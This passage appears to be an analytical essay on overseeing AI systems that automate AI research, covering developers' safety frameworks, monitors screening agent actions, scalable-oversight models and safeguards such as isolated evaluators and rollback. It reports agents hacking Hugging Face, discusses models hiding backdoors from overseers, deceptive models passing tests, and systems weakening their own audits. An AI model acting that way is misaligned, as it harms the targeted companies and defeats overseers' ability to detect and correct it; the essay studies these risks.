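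That is still an improvement, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including a staff survey, because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

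### What the frameworks require

The large developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to what their models can do. All three below cover automated AI research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it has cut the time needed for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and at Critical it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the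 process. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, treats a "dramatic acceleration" of research as a threshold. Anthropic tests for this by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of research, and publishes its own assessment in regular risk reports. The new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

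The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The company reaches one if AI has substantially sped up progress compared with the past, and the other if AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Evaluations are meant to give early warning of both. Internal governance bodies then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

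| Framework | What triggers the strictest level | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI that dramatically accelerates research, judged against a doubling | Assess the risk and explain its safeguards in a public report |
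| Google DeepMind | AI that can replace any Google team working on AI | Strengthen security and make a safety case, including for large internal deployments |

None of the frameworks states an allowed failure rate, either for one model or for a series of models. They describe risk in words instead. For example, Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk "very low but not negligible". If that means 1 in 10,000 for each model, the total risk across 50 models is 0.5%, but if it means 1 in 1,000, the total is 4.9%. Without a stated rate, nobody could tell whether the total risk of a series was more than Anthropic would accept, even if each report was reasonable by itself.

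### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Whether AI has doubled the speed of research depends on what one compares. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

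Both could be right about the doubling. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it

2/1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic has reached a doubling compared with its own past, but not compared with research without AI. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is also too wide to settle the question under either reading. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her own reading of the policy, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

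The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's own figure was at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and it rose to 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. A standard that applies only when a model is released comes too late for a chain of self-modification, because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor.

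Acceleration also makes it harder to stay within a risk budget. If a developer builds ten models a year and allows a total risk of 1% for the year, each model may carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. Showing this by testing alone takes about 3,000 clean trials in 36 days. If the pace doubles to 20 models a year, each may carry a risk of only 1 in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 clean trials in 18 days, so testing has to run four times as fast. At five times the original pace, which is OpenAI's Critical level, it has to run 25 times as fast. If the developer instead builds the same number of models and makes each one a larger improvement, the number of trials stays the same, but each new model is harder for the previous one to oversee.

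### Safety cases for a series of models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Google DeepMind has extended them to large internal deployments of models that reach its research thresholds, and OpenAI's September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes up the idea for training. Internal deployment and training are the right places to apply safety cases to a chain of self-modification, because a model can influence its successor long before release.

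A safety case normally covers one system, and small risks in separate cases add up over a series. A developer would therefore need an additional case for the whole series that states the total risk and lists the assumptions every case shares. One such assumption might be that the company's monitoring software works, and by then earlier models may have written much of it.

### Checking what the agents do

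Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If writing a change takes four hours and reviewing it takes one, AI that writes instantly makes the whole process five times as fast. Any further gain has to come from the review, so the developer has a growing incentive to shorten it or give it to an AI system too.

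About 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time, and an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026, these agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes the 50 most urgent to people.

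The flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People see about one in a million or fewer through this route. They can't check each step at this scale, but they choose the monitor, set its thresholds and look at the transcripts it scores as worst.

The number of blocked actions doesn't measure how well the monitor works. The monitor might have caught all of 21,000 harmful actions, caught a tenth of 210,000, or blocked mostly harmless ones. To estimate the detection rate, Anthropic would have to plant known harmful actions and count how many get through. It would also help to have reviewers read random transcripts. If they read 50 a week for a year and found nothing wrong, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.12% were harmful, but there could still be more than 50,000 harmful transcripts a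 week.

Most of the billion decisions are probably routine, such as opening a file, and few change an AI system. Even so, the number makes Yudkowsky's chain of a billion modifications seem less fanciful than it did in 2013. If one decision in a thousand changed the code or data of a future model, a billion changes would take about 80 years at the August rate, or eight years if the agents made ten times as many decisions.

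### How oversight depends on the capability gap

If people can't check every step, they might use a trusted AI system to check a stronger one, then use the stronger one to check its successor. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues modeled this kind of oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get something past it. They gave both sides Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

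They used four games. In one, a model hides a backdoor in code and the overseer has to find it. Another is a debate in which two sides argue for different answers before a judge. The other two are Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles, and a set of simulated war games. For each game, they estimated how skill at attack and at oversight rises with a model's general capability.

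When the strongest system was 400 points above its overseer in general capability, oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in backdoors and 9.4% in war games. Larger gaps lowered these chances further. The estimates already take into account passing oversight through intermediate systems.

A simplified version of their model shows why intermediate stages help only up to a point. Suppose the task favours the overseer by an advantage of A points, and the system is stronger by a gap of G points. The overseer then succeeds with probability

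1/(1 + 10^((G − A)/400))

With A = 400, an overseer succeeds about 91% of the time against a system of equal strength. Now suppose that the total gap is 800 points, and that every stage has to succeed:

| Stages | Gap at each stage | Success at each stage | Success of all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

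These numbers are only illustrative. Smaller gaps make each stage safer, but every stage adds some risk of failure even when there is no gap. With more than four stages, the added risk outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. This limits how much safety we can expect from small steps between generations.

The overseer's advantage would have to be much larger for a long chain. To keep the total risk over 500 stages to 1%, each stage can fail at most once in 50,000 times, which requires a lead of about 1,880 points even if the gap is negligible. In chess, that is roughly the world champion's lead over a weak beginner. A billion stages would require a lead of 4,400 points, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested such a model.

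The results assume that the stronger system always tries to defeat its overseer. A developer with good reasons to think that most models won't try can accept a lower rate of successful oversight. But the case for safety then depends heavily on those reasons, which come from the same kinds of tests that a deceptive model would try to pass.

AI might also help invent better oversight. The Decoder reports that Anthropic published a proof of concept in which AI agents beat the company's own baselines on a small safety research problem. The problem was suitable because the agents could measure their progress on it. Their success doesn't show that people could recognise a good answer to a problem that has no reliable score, such as whether a new model has the intended goals. Clark similarly worries that people may lack the intuition to judge the consequences if AI systems begin to set the agenda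 for their own training.

In one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. These figures give a rough idea of how much safety research benefits from the acceleration. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training, so the figures may understate the effort spent on safety.

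### Conditions that most proposals share

The proposed standards are based on different levels of trust in the system, but most require the same few safeguards. The version under test must not be able to alter its evaluator, because an evaluator that changes along with the system can stop measuring anything useful. This is harder than protecting a single file, because a model that writes most of a company's code may also write parts of the software that tests it. The developer therefore has to know who or what wrote each part and keep the evaluator's code under separate control.

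The system that proposes a change should not also judge it. Anthropic's separate evaluator formally meets this condition, but it is another copy of Claude. A model from another developer, or an older model, would be more independent, though an older model is weaker and so less able to judge the changes a newer one proposes.

Rollback requires a record of everything a change has influenced. Pu and colleagues cite a survey by Chen and co-authors that found little evidence of successful repair across successor systems. They also point out that a system that can modify its own audit or rollback procedures can weaken every later check. Those procedures therefore need at least as much protection as the evaluator.

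Someone has to repeat the checks after each change, especially if the change affects how the system makes later changes. In their survey, Pu and colleagues found that studies of reused improvement methods mostly measure gains in capability, and less often measure whether safety constraints still hold and whether people can still intervene. Developers' schedules make it hard to repeat the checks after every change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models completed training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A risk report every few months would cover several steps in the chain at once, and an assessment from August could not have tested the last model to complete training.

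Embedded outside evaluators could shorten that delay. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from several organisations, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that they would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of research that AI leads. McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate from this programme and had begun well before it. That assessment shows that such evaluators can learn a lot in 11 weeks but may be able to publish little if the company controls the redactions.

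The announced tasks do not include a power to block a change. For now, developers hold that power. OpenAI used it to pause some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, but the attack had already happened. For an irreversible failure, the decision to stop has to come before the change. A developer also has less reason to stop if its competitors carry on, which is the condition that Anthropic wrote into its policy. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mutually verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide.
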